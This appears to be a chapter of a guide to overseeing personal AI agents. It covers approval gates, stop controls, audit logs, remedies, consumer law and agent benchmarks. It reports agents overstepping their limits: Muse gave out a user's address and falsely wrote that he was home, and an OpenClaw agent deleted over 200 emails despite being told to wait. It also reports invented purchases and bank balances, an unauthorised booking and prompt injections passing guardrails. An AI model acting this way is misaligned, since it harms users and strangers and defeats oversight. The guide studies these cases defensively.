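A program called Sentinel controls what leaves Muse's virtual machine. When Muse requests an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval, Axios reported. Sentinel runs on the same machine as Muse, but Meta separates them at the system level.

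When Sentinel needs permission, it prompts the user directly. If Muse relayed the request, the user would have to trust the model that the gate is supposed to check. Suppose a hostile email causes an agent to try to send Ana's tax return to a stranger. If the agent writes the approval request, the request might read, "Send the documents to your accountant?" The agent might also skip the request and report that Ana agreed. A separate gate can take the recipient and attachment from the pending action and get Ana's answer without going through the model.

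An approval should also apply only to the action the user saw. If Ana approves a payment of €80 to one restaurant and the agent then changes the amount or the recipient, the gate should require a new approval.

*How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for OpenAI's agents, called dots. Users set preferences in Custom Rules for what a dot may do, and there is a separate check before it acts.

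Gates can also fail. According to Mathrubhumi, tests before Muse's launch found prompt injections that occasionally got past its guardrails. Meta calls Sentinel an agent, which suggests that it makes some judgments, and these can be wrong. A gate is most reliable when it checks something definite, such as whether a payment exceeds €80 or a recipient is new. It is much less reliable at recognising that a polite message is untrue or will hurt somebody's feelings. Ana therefore has to leave tact largely to the model, but she shouldn't rely on the model to keep to a spending limit.

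### Approval fatigue

Approval requests protect users only if they read them. Meta says that a design that follows the Rule of Two can still fail, for example if the user ends up "blindly confirming" a warning. Its executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving them reflexively, so Muse asks about sensitive actions and lets lower-risk ones through if the user has already authorised them. OpenAI gave the same reason in the 2025 Spec for not making a scope too narrow.

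Anthropic reports that users approved 93% of the permission prompts from Claude Code, its programming agent. Those prompts interrupted users without stopping any action. That is a good reason to ask less often, but the approval rate doesn't show whether users were careless.

The share of requests a user approves doesn't, by itself, show how carefully they check them. Suppose that five out of 100 requests are wrong. A careful user might refuse those five and two sound ones, while a careless user might refuse seven sound requests at random and approve all five wrong ones. Both would approve 93 requests. To tell these users apart, a developer has to know how many of the wrong requests they approve. One way to measure this is to insert requests that are clearly wrong but harmless, and count the refusals.

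The figure also comes from programming, where people can often restore an earlier version of their files, so they may reasonably approve a change to a file faster than they would a payment.

Other evidence on fatigue is indirect. Oh and colleagues found that reviewers trusted an agent less when it asked needlessly, but they didn't test whether the reviewers would have started approving without reading. Li and Feit's simulated typist relied too much on suggestions when they got better. If people do the same with better agents, they could become worse at catching the errors that remain.

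### Asking about 28 actions instead of 280

This example uses assumed numbers to show how the number of approval requests affects how many errors the user catches. Ana's agent takes 280 actions a week, of which 1.4 are wrong on average. If it asks Ana to approve every action, she skims the requests and catches 30% of the errors. If it asks only about the 28 riskiest actions, which contain 80% of the errors, she reads more carefully and catches 80% of those errors.

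| Per week | Ask about all 280 | Ask about the riskiest 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the actions she reviews | 1.4 | 1.12 |
| Errors she catches | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Errors she reviews and misses | 0.98 | 0.22 |
| Errors she never reviews | 0 | 0.28 |
| Errors that get through | 0.98 | 0.50 |

If the agent asks the user to approve a tenth of its actions instead of all of them, about half as many errors get through. At ten seconds per request, the user spends less than five minutes a week on approvals instead of about 47. Errors are also easier to notice because they make up 4% of the actions the user reviews, compared with 0.5% of all actions.

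Whether the shorter list is better depends on two figures, the share of errors it contains and the share of those that Ana catches. Asking selectively works better when:

share of errors in the shorter list × share of those she catches > share she catches when asked about everything

In the example, she catches 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of all errors with the shorter list, well above the 30% she catches when the agent asks about everything. If she still catches 80% of the errors in the list, it needs to contain only 37.5% of all errors to match that 30%. But if the sorting is no better than chance, the 28 actions contain 10% of the errors, and 1.29 errors a week get through. If the sorting works but she reads the shorter list as carelessly as the long one, 1.06 get through, slightly more than if the agent had asked about everything.

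The calculation counts all errors equally. If sorting by the four questions has put the serious errors in the shorter list, the 0.28 errors that Ana never reviews should mostly be minor ones, such as a misfiled newsletter, and the advantage is larger than the table shows. She can check this by occasionally looking through a sample of the automatic actions. If she finds a serious mistake among them, she should move that kind of action to "approve".

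An approval request should also give the user specific details to check, which "Allow Muse to continue?" does not. A request to send a message should show the recipient and the full text, and a request to pay should show the amount, seller and cancellation terms.

### The keyboard sale

*An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology online from Toronto, let Muse handle the Facebook Marketplace listing for his keyboard as an experiment in late September 2026. Within a day, Muse had agreed to a low price and given out Robb's address for a pickup. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse wrote "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, but TechRadar's *'You gotta never do that again'* reports that Robb was away.

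According to Sood's *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (2026), Robb learned of the visit only afterwards, when Muse told him. He then told Muse not to agree to any more pickups without checking with him.

Muse had access to everything it used, because it could read and write Robb's messages and had his address. Whether it also had the authority to act depends on the action.

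| What Muse did | Had Robb authorised it? | Suitable class |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the buyer's questions | Yes, by putting Muse in charge of the listing | Automatic |
| Accepted a low price | Only if his instructions left the price to Muse | Approve, below a minimum he sets |
| Gave out his address and agreed to a pickup | Not knowingly, by his account | Approve |
| Wrote that he was there | No, by his account, and it was false | Never, unless he has just confirmed it |

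Meta's account doesn't establish what went wrong. David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division, replied publicly that he had contacted Robb to investigate, and that in similar reports Meta had consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and asked correctly for permission. Sood points out that this doesn't settle Robb's case, and that Robb's screenshots don't prove that Muse exceeded a permission either. By 19 October, Robb and the buyer had made amends and Meta had been in touch with Robb about what went wrong, but Sataua's report gives no findings from the investigation.

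Both accounts could be true. Robb may, for example, have allowed Muse to message buyers without realising that this included sharing his address. Muse would then have stayed within its technical permission, but Robb would not have decided to invite a stranger to his home that night. A broad permission is weak evidence that a user has authorised an action they could not foresee.

Clearer instructions would have helped with the price. Robb could have set a minimum, as sellers did in Kasbah. His new rule about pickups is also useful, but if it is only an instruction, the model may not follow it. A gate could hold any message that contains his street and house number, but it would miss one that described the building without giving its address.

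### What the agent owes the other side

Robb could change his instructions after the sale, but the buyer, who drove half an hour because of what Muse wrote, had no control over it. He should at least have been able to rely on the pickup being real and on someone telling him if it was cancelled. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises one of OpenAI's new values, care, as attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following social norms. The Spec doesn't apply to Meta's models, but it is a reasonable standard for any agent that writes to strangers.

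The agent should therefore not state anything about its user that it hasn't checked. "I'll ask whether he's home" would have been true, and the buyer could have waited for the answer before setting off. The agent also has to handle the other party's information carefully. The buyer's name, messages and travel plans went to software he hadn't chosen and may not have known about.

It is more debatable whether the agent must also disclose that it is software. Nobody expects a notice on an automatic reply, and when Copilot moves a meeting, the other person gets an ordinary calendar update. Some users will worry that disclosure will lead a buyer to bargain harder or try to manipulate the agent, but staying silent offers little protection, because an attacker can send a prompt injection without being told that it is software.

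The case for disclosure is stronger when the other person will act on what the agent writes. Most people would take "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account to mean that Robb was at the door. If the buyer had known that software was writing, he could have asked for Robb to confirm personally before driving over. Confirming would have taken Robb a few seconds and saved the buyer an hour of driving. When Ana's agent writes to someone new, it should say in its first message that it is software acting for her, and it should get her confirmation before that person travels or pays.

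Muse needed an answer from Robb before it confirmed the pickup, and if he didn't reply, it should have told the buyer not to come. Disclosing that it was an AI would not have been enough to prevent the wasted trip, because a message that began "This is Matt's AI agent" and went on to say that he was at home would have been just as false.

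## Checking, stopping and undoing what the agent has done

Some mistakes get past every approval gate, so Ana needs a plan for the ones she discovers afterwards. She should stop the agent, revoke its access, establish what happened, reverse what she can, tell the people affected, and change the rule that allowed the action. She should stop the agent first because it can repeat a mistake many times while she is reading about it. Deadlines can change the order of the later steps. If a shop accepts cancellations only until noon, Ana should cancel the order before she investigates.

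### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was trying out an OpenClaw agent on her email. For weeks it had worked well on a test inbox with nothing important in it. She then connected her main inbox and told the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly (2026). The agent deleted more than 200 emails. (Axios later wrote that it had deleted files from her Mac, but Yue's own post mentions only the inbox.)

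LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* reports that the failure happened during "compaction" of the large inbox. In compaction, the harness replaces the older part of a session with a shorter summary when the session gets too long for the model. Dataconomy reports that the large inbox triggered a technical process that removed Yue's safety constraints. The model still had the task and the tools to carry it out, but no longer had the instruction to wait. The weeks of success on a small inbox were poor evidence of how the agent would handle the main one, because a small inbox would seldom have made the session long enough for compaction.

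Yue saw what was happening and told the agent to stop. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of her pleading with it by instant message. She couldn't stop it from her phone, and had to run to the Mac mini it was working on "like I was defusing a bomb". IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent afterwards apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again. Such a promise has no effect on the next run unless the harness stores it, and a later summary could drop it just as easily.

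Her instruction to wait and her orders to stop were both text, so they worked only if the model read and followed them. A gate in the harness would have held every deletion, whether or not the model still had her instruction.

### A stop control outside the conversation

When Ana types "stop" into a chat, the harness may not pass the message to the model until the current round of work ends, and the model then has to interpret it correctly. If she presses a stop button built into the harness instead, the harness immediately refuses every further tool request, whatever the model produces.

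The stop button should work from a phone, because an agent that works unprompted will often run while its user is away from the computer. It should cancel queued actions and suspend schedules and triggers, so that the next email doesn't restart the agent. According to OpenAI, users could interrupt a ChatGPT agent task, but they managed recurring tasks on a separate page. Someone who stopped Monday's report partway through might still have received one the following Monday.

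A stop control can't recall a request that a service has already received, and it can leave a job half done. If Ana's agent has cancelled her old flight but not yet booked the new one, stopping it leaves her without a seat. The harness should therefore show her which steps the agent completed and which it didn't.

The damage a runaway agent does depends on its speed and how long the user takes to stop it. Suppose an agent deletes one email per second. If Ana needs three minutes to reach her computer, she loses 180 emails. If she can press a stop button on her phone within 15 seconds, she loses 15. If the harness allows only 20 deletions an hour without a new approval, she loses at most 20 in the first hour, even if she doesn't notice the problem.

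Ana should try the stop control before she needs it. She can have the agent move 50 unimportant messages into a folder, press stop after about ten, and count how many more it moves.

### Cutting off access

Revoking the agent's access protects Ana if the stop control fails or if somebody else may have taken control of the agent. She should do this in the service's account settings, because the service can reject the agent's requests even when the harness has frozen. Some services keep accepting an access token until it expires, often within an hour, so she should check for new activity afterwards.

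A user doesn't always have to revoke all of an agent's access. If the agent bought the wrong lamp, she can remove its access to the shop and let it keep watching for flight changes. If it followed instructions in a hostile email, she should cut off its access to every connected account, because she doesn't yet know which ones the attacker reached.

Muse users can disconnect a service at any time, but the list of connected services may not show everything the agent can read. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, Reuters, 18 November 2026) describes a Meta employee whose Muse reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal. She wrote that she had never given it access to other apps. A colleague had found that Muse's default settings on Android let it see push notifications, which can contain message text.

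Reuters then repeated the test with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society. On an Android phone, Muse read Signal messages through the notification permission. On a Mac, it combined screenshots with accessibility tools, which Apple provides for people with disabilities. In both cases it used permissions granted during set-up instead of Meta's connectors. The same requests failed on an iPhone. To cut off an agent completely, a user therefore also has to remove its permissions in the settings of each phone and computer.

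### What an audit trail should record

An audit trail lets the user find out what went wrong. Suppose Ana asks her agent on Monday evening for "two more of the desk lamps I bought in spring". In spring she bought one box, which contained two lamps and cost €80. The agent orders two boxes, so four lamps are on their way and she has paid €160. A useful entry for this order has five parts:

| Part | Entry for the lamps | What Ana learns |
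|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Her message, Monday, 9:40 p.m. | She started the task, not a stranger's email |
| Information used | Receipt from April: one box of two lamps, €80 | The agent found the right receipt but misread the quantity |
| Permission relied on | Household purchases up to €200 without asking | Her own rule allowed the order |
| Action | Ordered two boxes for €160 with a one-time card | What she has to cancel |
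| Result | Shop's order number, dispatch on Tuesday at 10 a.m. | The order went through, and she has until ten to change it |

If Ana could see only the action and its result, she would know that she had too many lamps, but not whether to rewrite a rule, correct her preference profile or look for an attacker.

For changes the agent might have to reverse, the entry also needs to include the earlier state. "Moved lunch to 3 p.m." is not enough on its own to restore the calendar, because it leaves out the original time.

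The harness should write the log, because it carries out the actions, and the model should not be able to edit the log. Asking the agent what it did is a poor substitute, since it may make up an answer, as Muse apparently did when Jason Aten asked about his messages.

Even an official log can omit an agent's actions. OpenAI's compliance logs for companies that used ChatGPT agent included conversations but not individual actions, such as app requests or work on the virtual computer. An administrator could read what the agent had written about its work, but not check it against what the agent had done. Screenshots remained in the conversation history, but deleting a chat deleted them too. A user who finds a mistake should save the evidence before deleting anything.

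Meta promises Muse users a complete audit trail of what the agent has done and what it plans to do. Ana can use it to cancel planned actions before they happen. But the company that runs an agent also has an interest in the log. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* points out that companies can use such logs to show that a user authorised a purchase. Ana should keep her own copy if she expects a dispute.

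She can also compare the log with records that the agent's maker doesn't control, such as the shop's order history, her bank statement and her sent mail folder. If the log and the shop's order history differ on whether an order exists, the shop's record is usually the better evidence.

### Purchases that Muse may have invented

Agents sometimes report events that never happened. Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted behaviour by Muse. Some received messages about product orders they hadn't placed, a childcare request they hadn't made or career advice they hadn't asked for. One man was using Muse for weather and tide information when it added two bank balances to a message. He had never discussed banking with Muse and feared that the balances belonged to somebody else.

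*'An extreme privacy violation'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that another employee's Muse offered to message a seller about a coffee table, apparently based on a conversation that wasn't hers or his. A third employee said Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission.

Meta's spokesperson called these isolated incidents. He told Reuters that many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, information the model had made up, and that Meta had already dealt with them. Сизов (2026) reports in *Meta Muse плутає розмови та може розголошувати особисті дані* that Meta also said its employees test versions of Muse that differ from the public one.

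In early November, a member of Meta's Superintelligence team had told colleagues that built-in prompts push Muse to engage users between sessions, and that Muse appeared to hallucinate messages in response. This explanation is plausible, since a model that has to write a message when it has no news may invent some. But Reuters could not establish whether the bank details were invented or came from other people's accounts. Hallucination also can't explain the Signal messages, because the testers saw Muse read real ones.

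If Muse reports an order that Ana doesn't recognise, she should first look for it in the shop's order history and on her bank statement. If the order is there, she has to cancel it. Otherwise, she should report the message, because it may contain another customer's data. A log with the source of each piece of information would also help. If Muse quotes a balance and the log shows no bank or email among its sources, the model probably made the number up, although a fault that mixed up accounts might not appear in the log.

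### Undo, delay, compensation or nothing

How Ana can put a mistake right depends on the kind of action.

| Remedy | Example | What Ana does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo | A moved calendar event | Restores the old time | Somebody has already changed their plans |
| Delay | An email that the harness is holding | Cancels it before it goes out | She doesn't look in time |
| Compensation | An unwanted purchase | Returns it or claims a refund | She pays postage, or the seller refuses |
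| None | A home address that a stranger has read | Limits further harm | The stranger still knows where she lives |

Some actions that sound final can be undone for a limited time, and they belong in the first row until that time runs out. Gmail, for example, normally keeps deleted messages in its bin for 30 days, so Ana can restore them if she notices in time and the agent hasn't emptied the bin. This is another reason to act on deadlines before reading the whole log.

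A disclosure can't be undone, but the harm depends on what was disclosed. Ana can change a leaked password or cancel a leaked card, which makes the leaked information nearly useless. Because she can't do the same with her address, Muse's disclosure of it to a buyer in the keyboard sale was a more lasting loss than the low price.

### Holding periods

A holding period moves an action from "none" to "delay". The harness puts the finished email in a queue, notifies Ana, and sends it after a set time unless she cancels it, which is as easy as discarding a draft. Gmail's "undo send" works this way for up to 30 seconds, which suits a person who has just clicked the wrong button. If an agent writes an email at 2 a.m., the hold must last until its user has woken up and had time to read the notification.

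A held action goes ahead if the user does nothing, while an approval gate blocks the action until the user approves it. A hold suits actions that are usually right and would cause trouble if they waited indefinitely, such as confirming a dentist's appointment. Sending a tax return to a new recipient should require approval.

Whether a hold is worthwhile depends on the chance that the action is wrong, the chance that the user cancels it in time, and the harm this prevents:

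benefit of the hold = chance of an error × chance of catching it × harm avoided

Suppose 2% of the agent's emails contain a mistake, each mistake costs Ana the equivalent of €50, and she catches 60% of the mistakes during a three-hour hold. The hold then saves her an average of 0.02 × 0.6 × €50 = €0.60 per email, so she should use it if the delay costs her less than that on average. A three-hour delay doesn't matter for a dinner invitation for next month, but it makes "I'm running ten minutes late" useless. Ana should therefore set the hold by type of message, and shouldn't expect it to help with types she never checks.

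Holding a purchase can do more harm, because the price may rise or the last room may sell. With a refundable booking, the agent can secure the room at once and Ana can still cancel, but the refundable rate costs more.

### Purchase protection

Once an order has gone through, the user may have to rely on the payment company. Muse can use the payment service Link, and Meta says Muse is the first agent covered by Link's purchase protections. These protections include free cover for damaged or lost items, price drops, returns without a fee, and a return guarantee on eligible purchases.

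Most of the guarantee covers problems that any online shopper can have. Returns are the important protection against an agent's mistakes, because a buyer can send back the wrong lamp whether they or the agent chose it. But the guarantee applies only to eligible purchases, and Meta's announcement doesn't list an agent acting without authority as grounds for a refund. The employee with the non-refundable Airbnb booking might not be covered.

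A claim to the bank may not be simple either, because the bank can question whether a payment was unauthorised if the customer connected the card and gave the agent permission to use it. The question reached the US Congress in June 2026. Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026) reports Representative Bill Foster's concern about whether the law is clear enough for payments that go wrong because of an agent.

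### Who has to honour the agent's contract

In the United States, users are generally bound by the orders their agents place. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law, applies in every state except New York, according to the law firm Proskauer. Under section 14, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. The Act treats the software as a tool of whoever uses it, so the order counts as Ana's, much as if she had typed it. Its drafters had programs with preset rules in mind, but expected that courts could adapt the definition of an electronic agent if software began to act autonomously.

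Section 10 lets a person undo a mistake made while dealing with somebody else's automated system, such as ordering 22 lamps instead of two from a shop's website, if the system gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The buyer must promptly tell the seller, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. The seller can't remove this right in its terms.

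The Future of Privacy Forum reads the section more broadly, as allowing people to avoid purchases by a buying agent that gave them no chance to correct an error. This reading works for an assistant that belongs to the shop, but it is doubtful for Ana's own agent, because the Act requires that the individual made the error "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person". In the lamp order, Ana's agent made the error, and the shop's checkout probably displayed the quantity before the agent confirmed it. She would then have to rely on the general law of mistake, which helps a buyer more if the seller had reason to notice the error. A shop might be expected to question an order for 400 lamps to a flat, but probably not an order for four.

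Ana could try to recover the money from the company that runs the agent. Paul reports that Muse's terms make users responsible for what the agent does. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that courts may refuse to enforce terms that place all responsibility on the user if they find them unconscionable (grossly unfair). Until courts decide such cases, users are safer assuming that they will bear the loss.

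The European Law Institute, which drafts proposals for European law, would give consumers more protection. Its *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025) announced rules that its members adopted on 15 April 2025. The rules separate the consumer's contract with the assistant's supplier from the contract the assistant helps to make with a shop.

The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) explains the main provisions. Article 6 requires suppliers to offer a confirmation model (an approval gate) or an objection model (a holding period), or to let consumers opt out entirely. Article 12 covers conflicts of interest, and Article 15 requires suppliers to warn users about problematic trading partners they become aware of. Article 22 limits when an assistant's actions count as the consumer's. If the assistant departs from what people could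 reasonably expect of it, the consumer may not have to honour the contract.

At the same webinar, Sophia Tang of Wuhan University objected that this could be unfair to traders. A shop that receives an ordinary order can't tell what the customer expected of their software, and under Article 22 the shop could lose the sale after sending the goods. Tang also thought some of the liability rules might overburden suppliers. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission praised the added legal certainty but warned that some provisions might go too far and hold back innovation.

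The objection about traders is serious, but the rules also cover suppliers' liability to third parties, which could let a shop recover its loss from the company that built the assistant. Unlike Ana or the shop, that company can add a gate or fix the model, and it would have a stronger reason to prevent strange purchases if it had to pay for them. The rules are still only a proposal. The European Law Institute is preparing standard contract terms with UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on trade law, in a project due to end in March 2027.

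Recent UK guidance deals mainly with sellers' agents. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are as responsible for an AI agent as for an employee, even if another company designed it. Breaking consumer law can cost them up to 10% of worldwide turnover. An agent that handles a shop's refunds has to respect customers' legal rights and any longer return period in the shop's own terms. So if Ana bought from a British shop and its agent wrongly refused her a refund, the shop would be responsible.

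The guidance also gives the example of a company whose agent finds deals for customers. Under the guidance, the results should match what each customer asked for. A company that offers a personal agent would probably have similar duties to its users. But the guidance doesn't settle whether a consumer can get out of a contract that her agent made.

Regulators have since addressed personal agents directly. In a joint statement on 30 October, the CMA and the regulators for finance, data protection and communications explained how existing law applies to these agents (DRCF, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, 2026). In November the four regulators wrote to ministers about what they expect of firms that bring such products to market (DRCF, 2026). O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026) reports that the financial regulator published examples of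 good and poor practice on 30 November and said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

### Returning the lamps

Ana finds the agent's notification about the lamps at half past seven on Tuesday morning. It gives the quantity and the price, so she notices the mistake at once. She pauses the agent's purchases but leaves the flight watch on. The one-time card can't pay for anything else, so she only has to end the agent's session at the shop.

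The shop's order history shows that the order is real and that dispatch is at ten. She asks the shop to cancel one box, and if it agrees, she gets €80 back. If she had slept until eleven, she could still have used her right under EU law to withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. She might have had to pay for the return, perhaps €9, but she wouldn't have had to prove that the agent exceeded its authority, which would have been difficult because the order was within her €200 limit and her request was ambiguous.

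The same right doesn't cover a hotel room for a fixed date. If the agent had booked two non-refundable rooms instead of one, Ana could only have asked the hotel for a favour or tried to claim from the agent's maker.

The log also shows that the agent asked a neighbour to take in two parcels on Thursday. Ana writes to him herself to say there will be only one. Leaving this to the agent while she is still investigating would mean relying on the same software that just misread the order.

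She then has to change the rule so that the agent must ask her before placing a repeat order that costs at least 20% more than the last one. The lamps cost twice as much as in spring, so the harness would have held the order on price alone, whatever was in the box. Lowering the limit from €200 to €50 would also have stopped the order, but the agent would then ask about many purchases that were fine. Before turning purchases back on, she searches the log for other repeat orders of items sold in packs and finds that the agent has also ordered two boxes of printer cartridges, which she can still return.

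## Testing whether the agent is reliable and serves the user

Ana caught the extra lamps and cartridges because she remembered what she had meant to order. Before she lets her agent buy more, she needs to find out how often it makes such mistakes and whose interests it serves. Suppose a shop pays the agent's maker a commission, so the agent orders the right cartridges there even though they cost €6 more than elsewhere. The agent would still get full marks on a test that only counts errors, so Ana has to test its reliability and its loyalty separately.

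### Benchmarks for long-running assistance

*π-Bench* (2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and other institutions, tests whether an agent can work out what its user hasn't said. Five simulated users, including a pharmacist and a law trainee, each give the agent 20 tasks. Every task starts with a short request and has hidden requirements, such as a file format the user chose in an earlier session. The agent gets credit for meeting a hidden requirement unprompted or asking about it, but not if the user has to volunteer it. For example, an agent that meets two of five hidden requirements, asks about one and has to be told the other two gets a proactivity score of 3 ÷ 5 = 60%. A separate completeness score is the share of checklist items that the finished work satisfies.

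GPT-5.4 had the highest proactivity score, 67.0%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest completeness score, 67.6%. Kimi K2.5 scored 61.6% for completeness but only 43.1% for proactivity, so its users had to supply many of the details. The completeness score doesn't measure that effort. When the researchers removed the earlier sessions that a task depended on, the proactivity of the three models tested fell by 9.5 points on average, and their completeness by only 2.5. GPT-5.4 also simulated the users and graded the open-ended work, which could have helped its score, although expert auditors disagreed with less than 4% of the judgments.

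*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on an emulated Android phone with 23 apps. The agents could read a log of what the user had done on the phone, but not the preferences behind it. Of the 192 tasks, 42 had clear instructions, 86 left out the user's preferences ("order lunch for me today"), and 64 had no instruction, so the agent had to decide whether to act, ask or stay silent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, completing 60.4% of the tasks. It completed 94.4% of the easier tasks with clear instructions but only 44.2% of those that depended on preferences. Two thirds of its failures on the preference tasks came from not asking the user enough clarifying questions, and it asked an average of only 0.4 questions per task.

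When there was no instruction, 60% of Sonnet's failures were unwanted interventions and 20% were failures to act. The benchmark also measured whether agents stopped after the user refused an offer. The best model on this measure, a Qwen model, still carried on in about one in six cases.

Ana's agent will work for months, and *VibeLifeBench* (2026), built by the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu and the firm Evolvent AI, comes closer to that timescale. Its 200 tasks, from renovations to rental disputes, run for a median of 29 simulated days across 22 simulated services. As a task runs, a script changes the circumstances, often without notifying the agent. For example, it might mark a flight as delayed, and the agent will find out only if it checks the booking again.

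In one task, Li Wei is taking her parents to Japan for 20 days. The agent may book refundable flights and hotels on its own, but it must ask before any single charge above 5,000 yuan and may not spend more than 60,000 yuan in total. Her mother's passport expires too soon to meet the simulated entry rules. The expiry date is in the agent's files, but nobody points it out. A fake email also asks for a fee to speed up the visa. The seven models tended not to notice the passport problem until after they should have been choosing flights. No run refused the fake email's request, though this doesn't necessarily mean that an agent paid the fee.

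The score is the share of checks passed, with extra weight on safety. Claude Opus 5 led with 32.5 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.5 with 30.1, and the weakest model got 21.1. Each model attempted every task three times. Opus 5 averaged 41.2 on its best attempts and 23.8 on its worst, so one good run is poor evidence of how it will do on the next. It scored 51.1 on shopping but 21.8 on organising team events. It passed 52.0% of the checks made along the way in the first third of a task but only 37.7% in the last third, which is a reason to test an agent for weeks instead of an afternoon.

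These scores may make the agents look less useful than they are. Many checks require a lasting record in a particular form, and the agents almost never passed those checks. An agent that handled a delay well but kept poor notes would lose points even if its user was satisfied.

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) has the newest scores, from tests of 19 models in November and early December. Its 100 everyday tasks are based on patterns in more than 10 million requests to personal assistants. The agent starts with a realistic collection of files, typically about 190, some of them outdated or contradictory. It passes only if it meets every requirement, including the safety ones. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol 61.4%. Sol cost about $0.19 per attempt and Astra $1.10, so the most expensive model isn't always worth the price.

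Results also depended on the harness. Astra passed 65.3% of attempts in one harness and 55.4% in another. Among the five best models, the choice of harness made slightly more difference than the choice of model, so a model's score alone isn't enough to predict how a product will perform. Maintainers of OpenClaw helped write the study, but their harness came only third of five. A more serious weakness is that GPT-6.1 Sol graded most of the tasks and was also one of the models being tested.

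It also helps to look at why agents failed. In one *ShellBench* task, the agent had to choose a restaurant that a group could reach, afford and eat at, and name the files that supported its choice. It picked the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts but passed only 220. In 518 attempts, its only fault was leaving out a source. Ana would be happy with most of those choices, but a reviewer would need the missing source to check the agent's work.

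The benchmarks' scores aren't comparable, because 32.5 in *VibeLifeBench* is the share of checks passed, while 62.5% in *ShellBench* is the share of attempts that fully succeeded. Scores also depend on how much access the agent has. In *Claw-Anything* (2026), which gives assistants broad access to a simulated user's services and devices, GPT-5.5 completed only 34.5% of tasks on a single attempt.

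### What simulated users leave out

Language models play the users in *π-Bench* and *KnowU-Bench*, and *VibeLifeBench* scripts the user's messages. This makes the tests cheap and repeatable, but real people behave differently. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the same 165 customer-service tasks, using the same agent. The simulated users were too cooperative. They gave all the information early, were seldom unsure, and quietly changed course after the agent's mistakes instead of objecting. The agent succeeded more often with them than with people.

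On an index of resemblance to real users, people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating people. Simulated users also rated the agent too generously. When GPT-5.1 simulated the user, its overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale.

The choice of simulator can also change an agent's score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that success rates varied by up to nine percentage points depending on the model that played the user. Simulators overstated agents' success on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. They were worst at standing in for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a high score is weaker evidence that an agent will work well for those users. A biased simulator can also be hard to detect.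 *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a test in which researchers altered a simulated user to give one agent more favourable feedback. The alteration changed the agents' ranking, but none of the four sets of tests for simulators detected it.

A simulated user also faces no consequences when an agent makes a mistake, whereas Ana could miss a flight or have to apologise to Joana. Benchmarks can help Ana decide which agents to try, but she still needs to test her choice on her own tasks.

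### A trial on Ana's own tasks

Ana starts with 30 tasks of one kind she has already done, such as booking trains. She writes down which results she would accept for each before seeing the agent's suggestions, so that a persuasive one can't change her mind. The set should include a few tasks where the agent ought to ask a question, a few where it ought to do nothing because the trip was cancelled, and a suspicious email asking for money.

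When Ana tests the agent on a past task, it mustn't see what happened next. If it can read her whole mailbox, it may find the train ticket she bought in March and suggest the same one. A professional reviewer can set up a test account with copies of only the messages from before the purchase. Ana can turn off the agent's memory and connectors, then paste the relevant messages and a saved list of trains into a new conversation. This leaves out her preference profile, so she should also try some new tasks with everything on, deciding what she would do before she reads the agent's suggestion.

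During the trial, the agent's permissions should limit it to making suggestions. Ana runs each task three times, starting fresh each time, because agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, as the PARE results showed.

She then adds up what the errors would have cost her. Suppose one agent makes nine errors in 90 runs, each a €2 nuisance such as a seat in the wrong carriage. Another makes only one error, but it is a €120 ticket for the wrong day. The second agent has a much lower error rate, but its one error would have cost her more than six times as much as the first agent's nine combined.

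### How much 30 tasks can prove

Even a perfect result leaves considerable doubt. If an agent fails at a fraction p of tasks, and the tasks are independent, its chance of getting through 30 without an error is (1 − p)³⁰. To find the highest error rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence, Ana sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095

An agent that fails at almost one task in ten could still complete a 30-task trial without an error. After an error-free trial, the upper 95% confidence limit on the agent's failure rate is roughly 3 ÷ the number of tasks, which gives 10% for 30 tasks. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 tasks without an error. If the agent makes one error in 30 tasks, the limit rises to about 15%.

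Repeats don't count as additional tasks. If Ana runs ten tasks three times each, she has 30 results, but the agent may succeed or fail at the same tasks every time. In that case, she has evidence from only ten tasks, and the limit is 26%. She should run 30 different tasks three times each and count a task as failed if any of its runs fails.

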